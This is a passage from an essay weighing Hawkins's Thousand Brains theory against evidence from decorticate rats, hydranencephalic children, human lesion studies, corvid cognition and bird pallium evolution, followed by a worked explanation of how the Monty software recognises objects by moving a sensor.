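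Later experiments traced some of those circuits. The striatum, part of the basal ganglia, receives input from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky silenced each input separately in rats (*Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, 2022). The rats needed the cortical input to learn the skill but not to perform it. When they silenced the thalamic input, trained rats went back to pressing the lever as untrained rats do and could not relearn the task.

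By contrast, *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (Guo et al., 2015) reports that mice trained to reach for a food pellet needed activity in the cortex to do it. The results differ partly because grasping requires fine control of the digits and pressing a lever doesn't. The method also matters, because Guo and colleagues switched the cortex off briefly, whereas Kawai and colleagues removed it and let the animals recover. Ölveczky's laboratory compared the two methods in rats trained on the lever task and found that temporary silencing badly disrupted movements that survived permanent removal. A region that suddenly loses its usual input may stop working properly for a while, even if it can do the job alone. Sudden silencing can therefore make an area look more important than it is, while a long recovery can make it look less important.

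The motor cortex also matters when a rat has to put familiar movements in a new order. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) rewarded rats for pressing three levers in a particular sequence. Six rats practised one sequence until it was automatic. After losing the motor cortex, five of them returned to their earlier level within days. The exception was a rat that had always reached the levers in an oddly contorted posture. Seven other rats had to follow lights that showed which lever to press next, or remember a sequence the lights had recently shown. There were 12 possible sequences, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. After surgery, these rats did not do significantly better than chance, and a month of training did not restore their performance. They could still press single levers without difficulty, but they mostly turned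 to the wrong one.

In a third arrangement, rats that practised an automatic sequence alongside the task with the lights needed the motor cortex for both. Mizes and colleagues explain this with a simple network model, in which the lower circuits take over a sequence only if each step reliably predicts the next. Similarly, the keys in a typed password also occur in other words, so one keypress doesn't determine the next.

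This fits a proposal from Hawkins's group that practised skills eventually run without using a model of the world. The support is indirect, because these rats still had the rest of their neocortex and the experiments do not show that what they lost was a model with locations in it.

### Prediction in the hippocampus, cerebellum and basal ganglia

Rats without a neocortex have trouble learning places. In 1984 Whishaw and Bryan Kolb reported that decorticate rats could learn to swim to a platform they could see, but could not learn to find a hidden one by its position in the room. Rats with damage to the hippocampus have similar trouble when they must combine several distant landmarks. Rats without a hippocampus can still find a place by a single prominent landmark, so the 2025 review is too broad when it states that removing the hippocampus prevents rats from learning new tasks.

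Rats fail to learn places after surgery removes their neocortex, which shows that they depend on it for this learning. The map itself may still be outside the neocortex, because the hippocampus receives much of its information about the surroundings through the neocortex, and surgery that spares the hippocampus may still deprive it of that information. Goldfish are evidence that learning places does not require a neocortex.

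The cerebellum supports learned prediction of a narrower kind. In eyeblink conditioning, an animal receives a signal, such as a tone, shortly before a puff of air to the eye. After many repetitions, it closes the eye just before the puff is due. Cats without either cerebral hemisphere can learn to do this, according to a 1974 report. In rabbits, damage to a small group of neurons deep in the cerebellum abolishes the learned blink but leaves the reflex to the puff intact. So a mammal can learn to anticipate a sensation, with good timing, without any neocortex. But the animal's own movement doesn't cause the puff, so the learned blink isn't evidence of a forward model. To get such evidence, experimenters would have to alter the effects of a decorticate animal's movements and look for an aftereffect, as in the zebrafish experiments on delayed visual feedback.

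The most studied predictions in the basal ganglia are about reward. In the lever experiments, the basal ganglia also helped to produce a learned sequence at the right pace. BrainFacts' *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning* notes that signals from both the basal ganglia and the cerebellum can reach motor neurons through the brainstem, bypassing the motor cortex. A rat could perform a learned sequence without predicting what each movement will feel like.

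### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of a fetus's cerebral hemispheres are missing and fluid fills the space. The usual cause is a blockage of the arteries to the front of the brain, typically in the second trimester, and fewer than one in 10,000 newborns have the condition, according to *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn*. *Hydranencephaly*, an earlier review, reports that the thalamus, basal ganglia, midbrain and cerebellum are usually intact.

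Doctors have often classed these children as vegetative. Merker disagrees, partly because of what he has seen himself. He joined an internet group for their families, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and in 2004 spent a week with five of the families. The children were between ten months and five years old. They smiled and laughed, responded differently to familiar people, and preferred certain toys and tunes, which some apparently came to expect at their regular time of day. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys.

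If so, these children had learned that actions have effects and that events follow a routine. But the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from parents and one sympathetic observer with four hours of video. The only published study under good conditions that Merker could cite covered four children. Nobody varied the routine to see what a child expected. A simple test would be to stop a favourite tune partway and look for a reaction when the missing notes were due.

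Some cortex also usually remains, most often at the back of the brain and along the midline, but Merker doubts that it explains the children's behaviour. They generally hear better than they see, even though the visual cortex tends to survive and the auditory cortex is almost always gone. This is a good argument about hearing but a weaker one about everything else, since damage to the optic nerve can cause poor sight in these children. Merker also cites a girl, described by the neurologist Eduard Gamper in 1926, who smiled despite having no working brain tissue above the midbrain. Remnants of cortex therefore cannot have produced her smile, but smiling does not require a learned model.

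Merker writes mainly about consciousness, and his critics focused on that. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, objected that being awake is not the same as having experiences. The children's severe disabilities are more relevant to the question of intelligence. They can't walk or speak, so they might understand more than they can show, but no one has reported anything close to general problem-solving in them.

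Adults who suffer massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually do far worse, and may end up in a vegetative state. Merker argues that the adult brainstem has come to rely on input from the cortex, so the damage disrupts the brainstem too. Young brains can also compensate better. *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind* recounts how Yu-Chuan Tsang removed half the cortex from infant rats in the 1930s and later trained them in a maze. His results supported the view that such damage does much less harm in infancy than in adulthood.

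### Damage and general intelligence in adults

People with smaller injuries can take intelligence tests. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010) studied 241 patients with damage in different parts of the brain. They calculated g, the common factor in mental tests, and checked at each point in the brain whether patients with damage there scored lower. Lower scores were linked to damage in a fairly small network in the frontal and parietal cortex and the fibres that connect them. In Caltech's announcement, co-author Ralph Adolphs said the study could have found instead that g depends on the whole brain and not on any particular area.

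*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) revised this map using 23 tests and 473 patients from a registry in Iowa. Damage lowered g most consistently where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, in nearby areas involved in hearing, and in the fibres of the left hemisphere. Loss of connections between the frontal and temporal lobes was also linked to lower g. Many of the tests involve words, which may partly explain the emphasis on the left side.

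Both studies are strong evidence that adults rely on the neocortex, and on communication between its areas, to do well across many tests. They are less informative about which tissue is responsible, because an injury to a bundle of fibres can disable distant regions that look healthy on a scan. Hawkins could point out that a neocortex made of identical columns would still have some areas with more important connections than others, so the maps don't count against him.

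The results differ in rats. Merker describes a long research programme in which Robert Thompson damaged one brain structure after another and gave the rats a varied set of learning tests. The structures whose loss impaired every test included the basal ganglia, part of the thalamus, and several regions of the midbrain and brainstem. Thompson called them a "general learning system", and none of them is in the neocortex. Damage there might also have made the rats slow, inattentive or indifferent to reward, which would lower their scores on any test. But brain damage could have affected the human patients' scores in the same way, and the two kinds of study examined different parts of the brain. The human maps can't exclude a contribution from the brainstem, because people with serious injuries there are rarely well enough to spend hours on tests.

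### The old brain and the new brain again

This evidence gives some support to Hawkins's division of the brain. Decorticate rats still eat, mate, fight and want to play, as expected if older structures supply the drives. The evidence gives much less support to his claim that the neocortex does the learning. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette, in *Creatures of habit* (2015), that scientists had expected the lower circuits to handle instinct and the motor cortex to handle learned skills. But his rats could perform a skill without the motor cortex after learning it with the motor cortex intact, and cats learned a blink response without any neocortex.

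Comparative anatomists object to calling parts of the brain "old" and "new". Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, criticise the belief, still common in psychology textbooks, that evolution added new brain structures on top of old ones and that the new structures brought more complex abilities. They report that researchers who study the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject this belief. The best-known version came from Paul MacLean, who divided the human brain into a reptilian part, an early mammalian part and a recent one. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the basal ganglia, which he assigned to the reptilian part, were already present in the earliest jawed fish. Font notes in *Reptiles* that reptile brains have all the major subdivisions that other vertebrate brains have.

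Hawkins could drop the evolutionary story and keep a division of labour, since a structure can have a special function whatever its age. The criticism is a bigger problem for a common reading of the surgical experiments, which treats a rat without a neocortex as a stand-in for an earlier kind of animal. The rest of a rat's brain evolved alongside a neocortex and normally develops with one. After the surgery, the hippocampus no longer receives input it is adapted to use, and the striatum has lost the area that guided its learning. Lizards and crows never had those connections, so the limits of a decorticate rat are weak evidence of what a brain that evolved without a neocortex can achieve.

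## How can birds be intelligent without a neocortex?

Birds never had a neocortex, so they show what a brain can do without one better than rats whose neocortex was surgically removed. Parrots and corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, solve some problems about as well as apes do. How much this counts against Hawkins's theory depends on whether the birds plan or only repeat what earned them food before, and on whether their pallium contains the neocortical circuit in a different arrangement.

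### Crows with tools

New Caledonian crows use sticks in the wild to get insects out of holes. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive crows tasks that needed up to three tools in a row. A crow might use a short stick to fetch a longer one, then use that to fetch one long enough to reach food. Five crows used tools in sequence, four of them on their first trial. The crows didn't probe at random, but the researchers found no firm evidence of human-like planning. A crow that has often got food with long sticks may simply want any long stick it sees, and could then solve the problem one step at a time.

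Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, made this harder by putting each stage out of sight of the others. In one version, a crow had to use a stick to get a stone out of a tube, then drop the stone on a platform to release meat. There was also a decoy, such as a second tube holding a useless tool. A crow that had picked up the stick couldn't see the stone, the decoy or the meat, so it had to remember where each was and what it was for. The crows managed this, and *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, counts it as planning up to three steps ahead. The crows already knew how each tool worked, so the experiment shows that they can remember and order familiar steps, but it is weaker evidence that they can understand a new one.

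Building a new tool is a better test of that. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern, Danel and colleagues gave eight crows a box with food inside and some short pieces, such as hollow tubes and rods that fitted into them. No single piece could reach the food. Four of the crows joined pieces into a longer tool without any training, and one made tools from three and four pieces. Past rewards can't have taught the crows to join pieces they had never joined before. They may have discovered the first join by accident while handling the pieces, but that would not explain why they joined them mainly when the food was out of reach. The researchers thought the crows might have simulated the result in their heads, but wrote that the underlying processes remain opaque.

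### Jays that store food and ravens that keep a stone

Scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and wax worms. Jays prefer the worms to peanuts, but only when the worms are fresh. Jays that had learned that worms go bad searched for worms 4 hours after hiding the food, but for peanuts after 124 hours. The researchers had removed the food before the test, so its smell couldn't have guided the birds.

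In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether jays prepare for the future. On some mornings the jays woke in a room where they got breakfast, and on others in a room where they got none. One evening the researchers gave them nuts that they could hide in either room, and the jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In another experiment that year, jays learned to store the food they would want when they came back for it, even if they had just eaten their fill of it.

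A jay could do some of this without planning for tomorrow if it tends to hide food in places where it has been hungry. In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment with Eurasian jays to distinguish that habit from planning. The birds spread their food evenly over the available places, which fitted neither explanation. The evidence for planning in jays comes from a few experiments with few birds, and at least one later test did not support it.

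The evidence from ravens led to a sharper dispute. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to trade a token for food. The researchers then showed the ravens the box when they had no stone, and took the box away. Next they offered the ravens a tray that held the stone and several distractors, and 15 minutes later they brought the box back. The ravens usually chose the stone, kept it and used it, and they still did well after a 17-hour delay.

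The same year, Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the stone and the token had earned the ravens food many times, while the distractors never had. A raven could therefore pick the object it valued most without expecting to see the box again. *What can associative learning do for planning?* tested this objection with simulated animals. The model gives each object a learned value and updates it by the delta rule, the error-correcting formula from the head-turning example.

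Suppose food is worth 10, a stone starts at 0, and each reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap between them. After 20 rewards the stone is worth about 8.8, while a distractor that never led to food is still worth 0. The simulated raven, which has no representation of the box, takes the stone because it has the highest value of anything on the tray. The simulations reproduced both the ravens' choices and the difference between the ravens' results and those of apes in an earlier study.

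A better test offers the bird two tools it has already used to get food, only one of which will be useful later. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, crows watched an experimenter set up one of two devices. Five minutes later, in another place, they chose among five objects, and ten minutes after that they could get to the device. Three of the four crows changed their choice according to which device they had seen, which a fixed value for each tool can't explain. The result doesn't come from an inherited skill either, because the birds had learned to use both tools in the aviary, and wild crows of their population use neither.

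A crow could still pass with a learned rule such as "after the stone device, take the stone". It would have to remember for five minutes which device it had seen, but it wouldn't have to picture the device coming back. Only four of the nine crows completed the training, which also limits what we can conclude about the species from the experiment. The tool experiments are good evidence that some crows can act on things they can't see and combine what they know in new ways, but they don't establish how far ahead the birds plan.

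### How general is a bird's intelligence?

Skill with tools or hidden food could be a narrow talent, like an electric fish's ability to cancel its own pulse. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested eight young ravens on a wider range of tasks, adapted from a set designed for primates. By four months, the ravens performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans in tasks about quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. They did worse on some spatial tasks, though this may partly be because tests designed for primates suit birds less well.

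*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* is more cautious about New Caledonian crows, and describes it as uncertain whether their abilities extend beyond their exceptional tool use. The claim of broad ability is therefore stronger for corvids as a family than for any one species, because different experiments have used different birds. No bird can learn nearly as wide a range of things as a human. But Hawkins counts a mouse as intelligent in the same sense as a human, and by that standard it is hard to exclude a raven on the basis of its behaviour.

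None of these tests measures whether birds predict the sensory results of their own movements, but birdsong provides some evidence that they do. In 2009 Samuel Sober and Michael Brainard fitted Bengalese finches with headphones that played their own song back slightly too high or too low. Over about two weeks, the finches shifted their pitch in the opposite direction. After the researchers restored normal sound, the pitch drifted back. This resembles the aftereffect in the animal with a motor on its head and shows that the birds had stored a correction.

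In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played a burst of noise over one syllable of zebra finches' songs about half the times the birds sang it. Some midbrain neurons fired less after the noise, and fired more at the moment when the noise could have come but didn't. The birds had evidently learned to expect a certain chance of noise. These neurons signal how well the song went compared with what the bird expected, so they reflect a learned prediction about the bird's own action, though not a full forecast of the sound.

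### Counting neurons

A crow's brain weighs about as much as a few sugar cubes, so for a long time its abilities were a puzzle for anyone who linked intelligence to brain size. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. They dissolved the tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and added a label that sticks only to the nuclei of neurons. The total is then

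neurons = volume of suspension × nuclei per millilitre × share of nuclei with the label

so 10 millilitres with 100 million nuclei per millilitre, 60% of them labelled, would mean 600 million neurons. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the subject, reports that songbirds and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The largest parrot in the study, a macaw, had about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium. A rhesus macaque has about 1.7 billion in its cerebral cortex, although the monkey's brain is roughly four times as heavy.

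Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* used the same counts to compare the pallium with the cerebellum. Parrots have about 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum. The ratio is 0.98 in songbirds and 0.7 in other birds, but only 0.26 in mammals. The most versatile birds thus have unusually many pallial neurons, as one would expect if versatile behavior depends largely on the pallium.

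The neuron counts remove the objection that a bird's brain is too small for complex thought. They don't show how the neurons are connected, and having many neurons would help almost any kind of circuit.

### Columns in the sensory areas

The wiring was hard to see because the bird pallium looks like a set of lumps under the microscope. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho and colleagues (2020) used polarised light, which nerve fibres affect differently depending on the direction they run. They combined measurements at several angles to map fibre directions throughout the brain. They also injected tracers to follow local connections in pigeons and barn owls.

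They studied two parts of the pallium: the hyperpallium, at the top of the brain, and the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large mass below it. In the sensory areas of both, fibres ran in two main directions at right angles, much as they run along and across the layers of the neocortex. Short-range connections formed a repeated, column-like circuit that was very similar for vision, touch and hearing. Long fibres crossed the columns and linked them to each other and to distant areas.

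This arrangement is the best anatomical support for the idea that birds have something like a neocortex. However, *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, 2021) stresses that it occurs only in the sensory areas. The areas that combine information or control movement consist of clusters without visible layers or columns.

The most important of those areas for planning is the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), at the back of the bird's pallium. Many researchers treat it as a counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, which helps mammals plan and hold information in mind. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes the NCL as a hub with connections to and from sensory, emotional and movement-related areas, but without the columnar circuit of the neocortex.

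Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert recorded from single NCL neurons in two carrion crows in 2020. On each trial, a very faint light either appeared or didn't. After a delay, a cue indicated which response meant "yes" and which meant "no", so during the delay the crow could decide whether it had seen a light but couldn't yet prepare a movement. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* reports that about 225 milliseconds after the light came on, many neurons responded according to its brightness. From roughly 380 milliseconds to a second, activity instead matched the answer the crow would give, even when that answer was wrong.

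Nieder's team interpreted the later activity as a sign of conscious experience. *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* objects that the crows made a decision about a stimulus, and that this doesn't show whether they experienced it. The objection doesn't affect the question of intelligence, because neurons in a part of the pallium without known columns still represented a judgement distinct from both the stimulus and the plan for a particular movement. Scientific American's *Bird Brains Are Far More Humanlike Than Once Thought* reports the team's view that the ability may have existed before mammals evolved or may have arisen separately in birds.

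### Inherited or invented twice?

Two structures are homologous if both descend from one structure in a common ancestor, as a human arm and a bat's wing do. They are convergent if they evolved their similarity independently, like the wings of bats and insects. Harvey Karten, who began tracing sensory pathways in pigeons in the 1960s, argued for homology. He found that one group of neurons in the DVR receives signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. In the neocortex, neurons in layer 4 do roughly the first job, those in layers 2 and 3 the second, and those in layers 5 and 6 the third. Karten proposed that birds and mammals inherited these cell types from a common ancestor, and that mammals stack them in layers while birds keep them in separate clusters.

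Studies of gene activity gave him some support. In 2012 Jennifer Dugas-Ford and colleagues found that genes typical of layer 4 in mammals were active in the input areas of the bird pallium, and genes typical of layer 5 in its output areas. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* compared chickens and turtles and proposed that the last common ancestor already had several of the neuron types now found in different layers of the neocortex. These neurons would then have become stacked in layers in mammals and spread out sideways in the ancestors of birds and reptiles.

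The main objection is that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different compartments of the embryonic pallium (*Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality*). The neocortex grows from the upper compartment. The lower compartment produces much of the DVR in birds, but in mammals it mostly produces the amygdala and the smell cortex. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a study of geckos and turtles, concludes that the common ancestor probably had all these compartments, and that each lineage then developed them in its own way.

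Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 brought far more data to the dispute. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, first posted as a preprint, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) measured which genes were active in almost 92,000 cells from the adult chicken pallium. They sorted the cells into types by gene activity and looked for the closest matches in mice and lizards using three methods. Nearly all the inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, had clear counterparts in mice, as did the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus. The excitatory neurons in the rest of the pallium had diverged much more.

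If Karten's proposal is right, the DVR neurons that receive sensory signals should resemble neurons in layer 4 of the neocortex. In chickens, they most resembled neurons in the smell cortex of mice, as the embryonic account predicts. But the corresponding input neurons in the hyperpallium did resemble neurons in layers 4 and 5, so the hyperpallium may share ancestry with the neocortex.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that neurons with similar gene activity can have different connections. Many neurons in the mesopallium, a region between the hyperpallium and the lower DVR, have gene activity similar to that of neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex. In mammals, some deep-layer neurons send signals to the thalamus, whereas mesopallial neurons mostly connect to other parts of the forebrain. The preprint called this similarity a homology, but the published abstract in *Science* says only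 that the gene activity is "akin to" that of the deep layers.

*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) compares the DNA that controls the genes. Every cell in an animal carries the same genes, and short stretches of DNA called enhancers help determine which are active in each type of cell. The team trained neural networks to recognise a cell's type from its enhancers. They then tested networks trained on mouse or human cells with enhancers from chicken cells, and checked which mammalian cell type each network predicted.

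The networks matched inhibitory neurons and supporting cells almost one to one, even though they had not been trained on chicken DNA. Matches for excitatory neurons were looser, and one type often matched several others. The strongest match was again between the mesopallium and the deep layers. The networks also found a moderate resemblance between one input area of the DVR and neurons in layers 4 and 5, which supports Karten's proposal more than the gene activity result does. The two methods therefore agree on the overall pattern but not on every cell type.

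Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied how the circuits form. They injected embryos of different ages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that formed soon after the injection stayed labeled, so the team could tell which part of the circuit formed first.

| Circuit | Neurons in the circuit that form first |
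|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Output neurons |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Output neurons |
| Gecko DVR | Input neurons |
| Chick DVR | Input neurons |
| Chick hyperpallium | No fixed order |

In mice, a single stem cell can produce all the excitatory neurons of the circuit, while in the chick DVR they come from at least two kinds of stem cell in different places. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits most likely evolved separately and became similar because they do similar work.

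That conclusion depends partly on how the team defined homology. They assumed that homologous neurons must develop in equivalent ways, so they would count neurons that express matching genes but have different developmental origins as convergent. Someone who defines a cell type by the genes it expresses in adulthood could read the same match as homology. The team also concede that their method can't rule out an inherited circuit whose development changed over time, although they think this less likely. They had only two or three gecko embryos for each developmental stage.

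Zaremba and colleagues provide the best reason to take convergence seriously. In adult chickens, several neuron types in the hyperpallium are practically indistinguishable from those in the lower DVR. Yet in the embryo, the two regions come from separate cell lineages and look different, and the similarity appears only around hatching. They suggest that the large increase in sensory input after hatching may complete it. If two regions of one brain can develop nearly the same cells from different starting points, two lineages of animals could also evolve them separately. Similar adult cells are therefore weaker evidence of shared ancestry than they seem.

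The title of Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025) overstates the findings, because the researchers compared cells in chickens and did not study intelligence. Their results favour partly independent evolution, in which birds and mammals started with the same inhibitory neurons and a similar hippocampus but evolved much of the excitatory circuit differently.

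### A neocortex in all but name?

A supporter of Hawkins can reply that birds have essentially the same circuit as the neocortex, in a structure with a different name. They would have to give up the claim that general intelligence needs the mammalian organ, but could still claim that it needs the circuit. The reply is consistent with birds and mammals having inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, which would make it older than mammals, or having evolved it separately, which would suggest that it is a good solution. If they inherited it, chickens and turtles would have it too, so the circuit alone could not explain why crows do so much better. Hawkins could attribute that difference to the number of neurons, as he does with mice and people.

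The shared circuit is much simpler than the one Hawkins describes. It receives input, combines it and sends output, as almost any sensory system must. Hawkins's column also has to receive movement signals, track a location on an object and use that location to predict the next sensation. Nobody has shown that a bird's sensory columns do this. Some of the anatomy differs too. In Hawkins's model, every column has its own output to motor centres, while in the DVR the output neurons are in a separate region. His model also relies on deep-layer neurons that send signals to the thalamus, but the most similar bird neurons mostly send theirs elsewhere.

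Even a perfect match in the sensory areas would leave out the NCL, the area of a crow's brain that researchers most often connect with planning and abstract thought. Hawkins holds that these abilities use the same columns as touch, but researchers have found no columns in the NCL.

In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün (2024) looks instead for features that clever birds and mammals share, however their brains are laid out. The candidates are many neurons in areas that combine information, an area like the prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of dopamine to such areas, and neurons that can keep information active briefly. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps animals learn from reward. The NCL receives more of it than any other part of the bird pallium. Some of the dopamine fibres there wrap around single neurons like baskets, which may let them act as selectively as fibres that target one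 layer of the neocortex.

The connections in bird and mammal brains also have a similar large-scale organization. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* mapped the connections between regions of the pigeon's forebrain. According to the summary in *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex*, the regions form tight local groups joined by a few hubs, including the NCL.

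| Shared feature | Bird sensory areas | NCL |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated column-like circuit | Yes | Not found |
| Very rich dopamine supply | No | Yes |
| Hub that joins many other regions | No | Yes |
| Activity that bridges a delay | Not the main evidence | Yes, in crows |

On present evidence, the features that the NCL shares with the prefrontal cortex are more likely than columns to explain planning, but this evidence is only correlational. Pigeons have an NCL and the same network of hubs but don't build tools, so something else must also be needed, perhaps a larger number of neurons. The hippocampus may matter too, particularly for birds that store food. In 2021, Hannah Payne and colleagues found place cells in the hippocampus of the tufted titmouse, which hides seeds. The conserved cell types suggest that birds and mammals inherited much of this system from a common ancestor.

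Hawkins's group has looked at other species, but mainly mammals. In a November 2025 session, *Cortical Columns Across Species*, the Thousand Brains Project, which develops software based on his theory, reviewed how columns, synapses and the branches of neurons vary between mammals. The team concluded that the differences probably reflect experience and ecological demands rather than different functions. The review supports a common neocortical method only if the team is right about the cause, and it doesn't address animals that lack a neocortex. A reader on Numenta's forum had earlier suggested, in *Shared brain structure among different intelligent species*, that an intelligent brain without cortical columns would falsify the theory, and named corvids, parrots and octopuses.

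Crows don't yet falsify the circuit claim, because an area can lack visible columns and still contain the same connections in a less orderly layout. Octopuses and bees would be clearer counterexamples anatomically, but the evidence that they are broadly intelligent is weaker. To test the claim in birds, researchers could trace the connections of single neurons in a crow's NCL, then briefly silence the area while the crow chooses a tool for a device it saw five minutes earlier. If silencing made the crow choose by habit, and the tracing found no repeated circuit like a column, the crow would be planning with tissue that lacks the circuit Hawkins considers essential.

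## How does Monty work, and what has it been shown to do?

Hawkins's claim about machines depends on whether programs built on his principles work, regardless of what crows turn out to have in place of cortical columns. Monty, the first such program, identifies household objects and their orientation by moving a small sensor over them. The Thousand Brains Project develops Monty as open-source software and named it after Vernon Mountcastle.

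### Sensors, models and messages

Monty's learning modules are its version of cortical columns. Each one learns models of whole objects from what a single small sensor detects as it moves. A sensor module prepares the raw input, and a motor system moves the sensor. These parts exchange messages in one format, a pose (location and orientation) with optional features such as colour. The format doesn't depend on the kind of sensor, so an engineer could in principle replace a camera with a touch sensor without changing the learning module.

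Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) reported the first measured tests of the program in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, which they posted in July 2025 and published in *Neural Computation* in 2026. Their sensor was a simulated camera that measures colour and depth in one patch of 64 × 64 pixels at a time. For each patch, the sensor module reports only the location and colour of the central point, the direction the surface faces there, the directions in which it curves most and least, and how strongly it curves. The camera can swivel in one place, like an eye, or travel along the surface, like a finger.

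A model of an object is a list of such points, each with a location in the object's own reference frame, the orientation of the surface there, and the features. To teach Monty a mug, the researchers give it the object's name and how the mug is turned. As the sensor moves, the learning module adds each movement to the previous location, which is path integration, and stores the orientation and features at the new one. It skips points nearly the same as ones it already has. If the mug later appears at another angle, the module uses the angle it is given to place the new points in the same frame.

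### How Monty recognises an object

When the sensor first lands on an unidentified object, it could be at any stored point on any object that Monty knows. For each of these points, the learning module calculates which rotations of the object would make the stored surface orientation match the sensed one. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module*, there are usually two, because a direction of curvature looks the same when reversed. On a flat surface there are many, and the module tries a sample of them. Because it calculates the rotations instead of choosing them from a list, it can find one that wasn't in its training.

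The result is thousands of hypotheses, each made up of an object, a rotation, a location and an evidence score. After every movement the module updates them all in the same way, apart from any that have fallen too far behind to be worth the effort:

new location = old location + movement, turned into the object's reference frame

new evidence = old evidence + match of surface orientation + match of features

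The orientation match ranges from −1 to 1 and the feature match from 0 to 1. If no stored point is near the new location, the evidence for the hypothesis falls by 1. Colour can only add evidence, so Monty can still recognise a blue copy of a red mug.

Suppose Monty has learned models of a mug and a soup can, both 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall. Locations are given in centimetres to the right, upwards and towards the viewer from the centre of the base. The mug's handle sticks out to the right, and its outermost point is at (7, 5, 0). The sensor has touched several places on the front wall of the object, all of which fit both models, and is now halfway up the front.

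Monty chooses its next movement using what Leadholm and colleagues call the hypothesis-testing policy. It overlays the two leading candidates and finds the point on the first that is farthest from the second. The mug's rim coincides with the edge of the can, but the outermost point of the handle is 3 cm from the can's wall. The learning module therefore signals the motor system to move the sensor 7 cm to the right and 4 cm away from the viewer. There the sensor detects a surface whose orientation and colour match the stored handle well, scoring 0.9 and 0.8.

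| Hypothesis | Location before | Movement in the object's frame | Location after | Stored there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, handle to the right | (0, 5, 4) | (7, 0, −4) | (7, 5, 0) | Handle | 6.2 → 7.9 |
| Can | (0, 5, 4) | (7, 0, −4) | (7, 5, 0) | Nothing | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Mug, handle to the left | (0, 5, −4) | (−7, 0, 4) | (−7, 5, 0) | Nothing | 5.8 → 4.8 |

The last row shows why the module has to convert the movement into the object's frame. If the mug is facing the other way, the sensor started on the back of the mug, and a movement to the right in the room is a movement to the left in the mug's frame.

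Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead. With a margin of 20%, every rival must score below about 6.3, which is 80% of the leader's 7.9. Both rivals do, so Monty reports a mug with its handle to the right. Before the movement, the cut-off was about 5.0 and all three hypotheses were still possible. If the mug had been an unfamiliar colour, the leader would have scored only 7.1, which would still have been enough. Real episodes take longer because many hypotheses place the sensor at slightly different points on the same object. After 500 steps without a winner, Monty gives its best guess.

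A plain can is the same all the way round, so several rotations would stay tied indefinitely. If the tied rotations all belong to one object and barely change for several steps, Monty reports that the object is symmetrical and stops.

### How closely this follows the theory

The cycle resembles the one Hawkins proposes for a cortical column, but it differs in two ways. In Hawkins's theory, the column updates its location before the next sensation arrives. Monty calculates the movement by subtracting the last sensed location from the new one, so it can't update a hypothesis until the sensor has reported from its new position. Each hypothesis still implies what the sensor should find there. The update also isn't a forward model in the sense used in motor control, because no part of it takes a motor command and predicts its result. The hypothesis-testing policy is closer to a forward model,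 since it uses the stored models to work out where a movement would be informative before making it.

The other difference is that Monty stores its candidates as a list of coordinates, where thousands of locations can't interfere with one another. Numenta's simulated column could confuse its candidates when there were too many. Monty's success therefore supports the idea of recognising objects by location and movement, but it isn't evidence that neurons could do this.

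### Seventy-seven household objects

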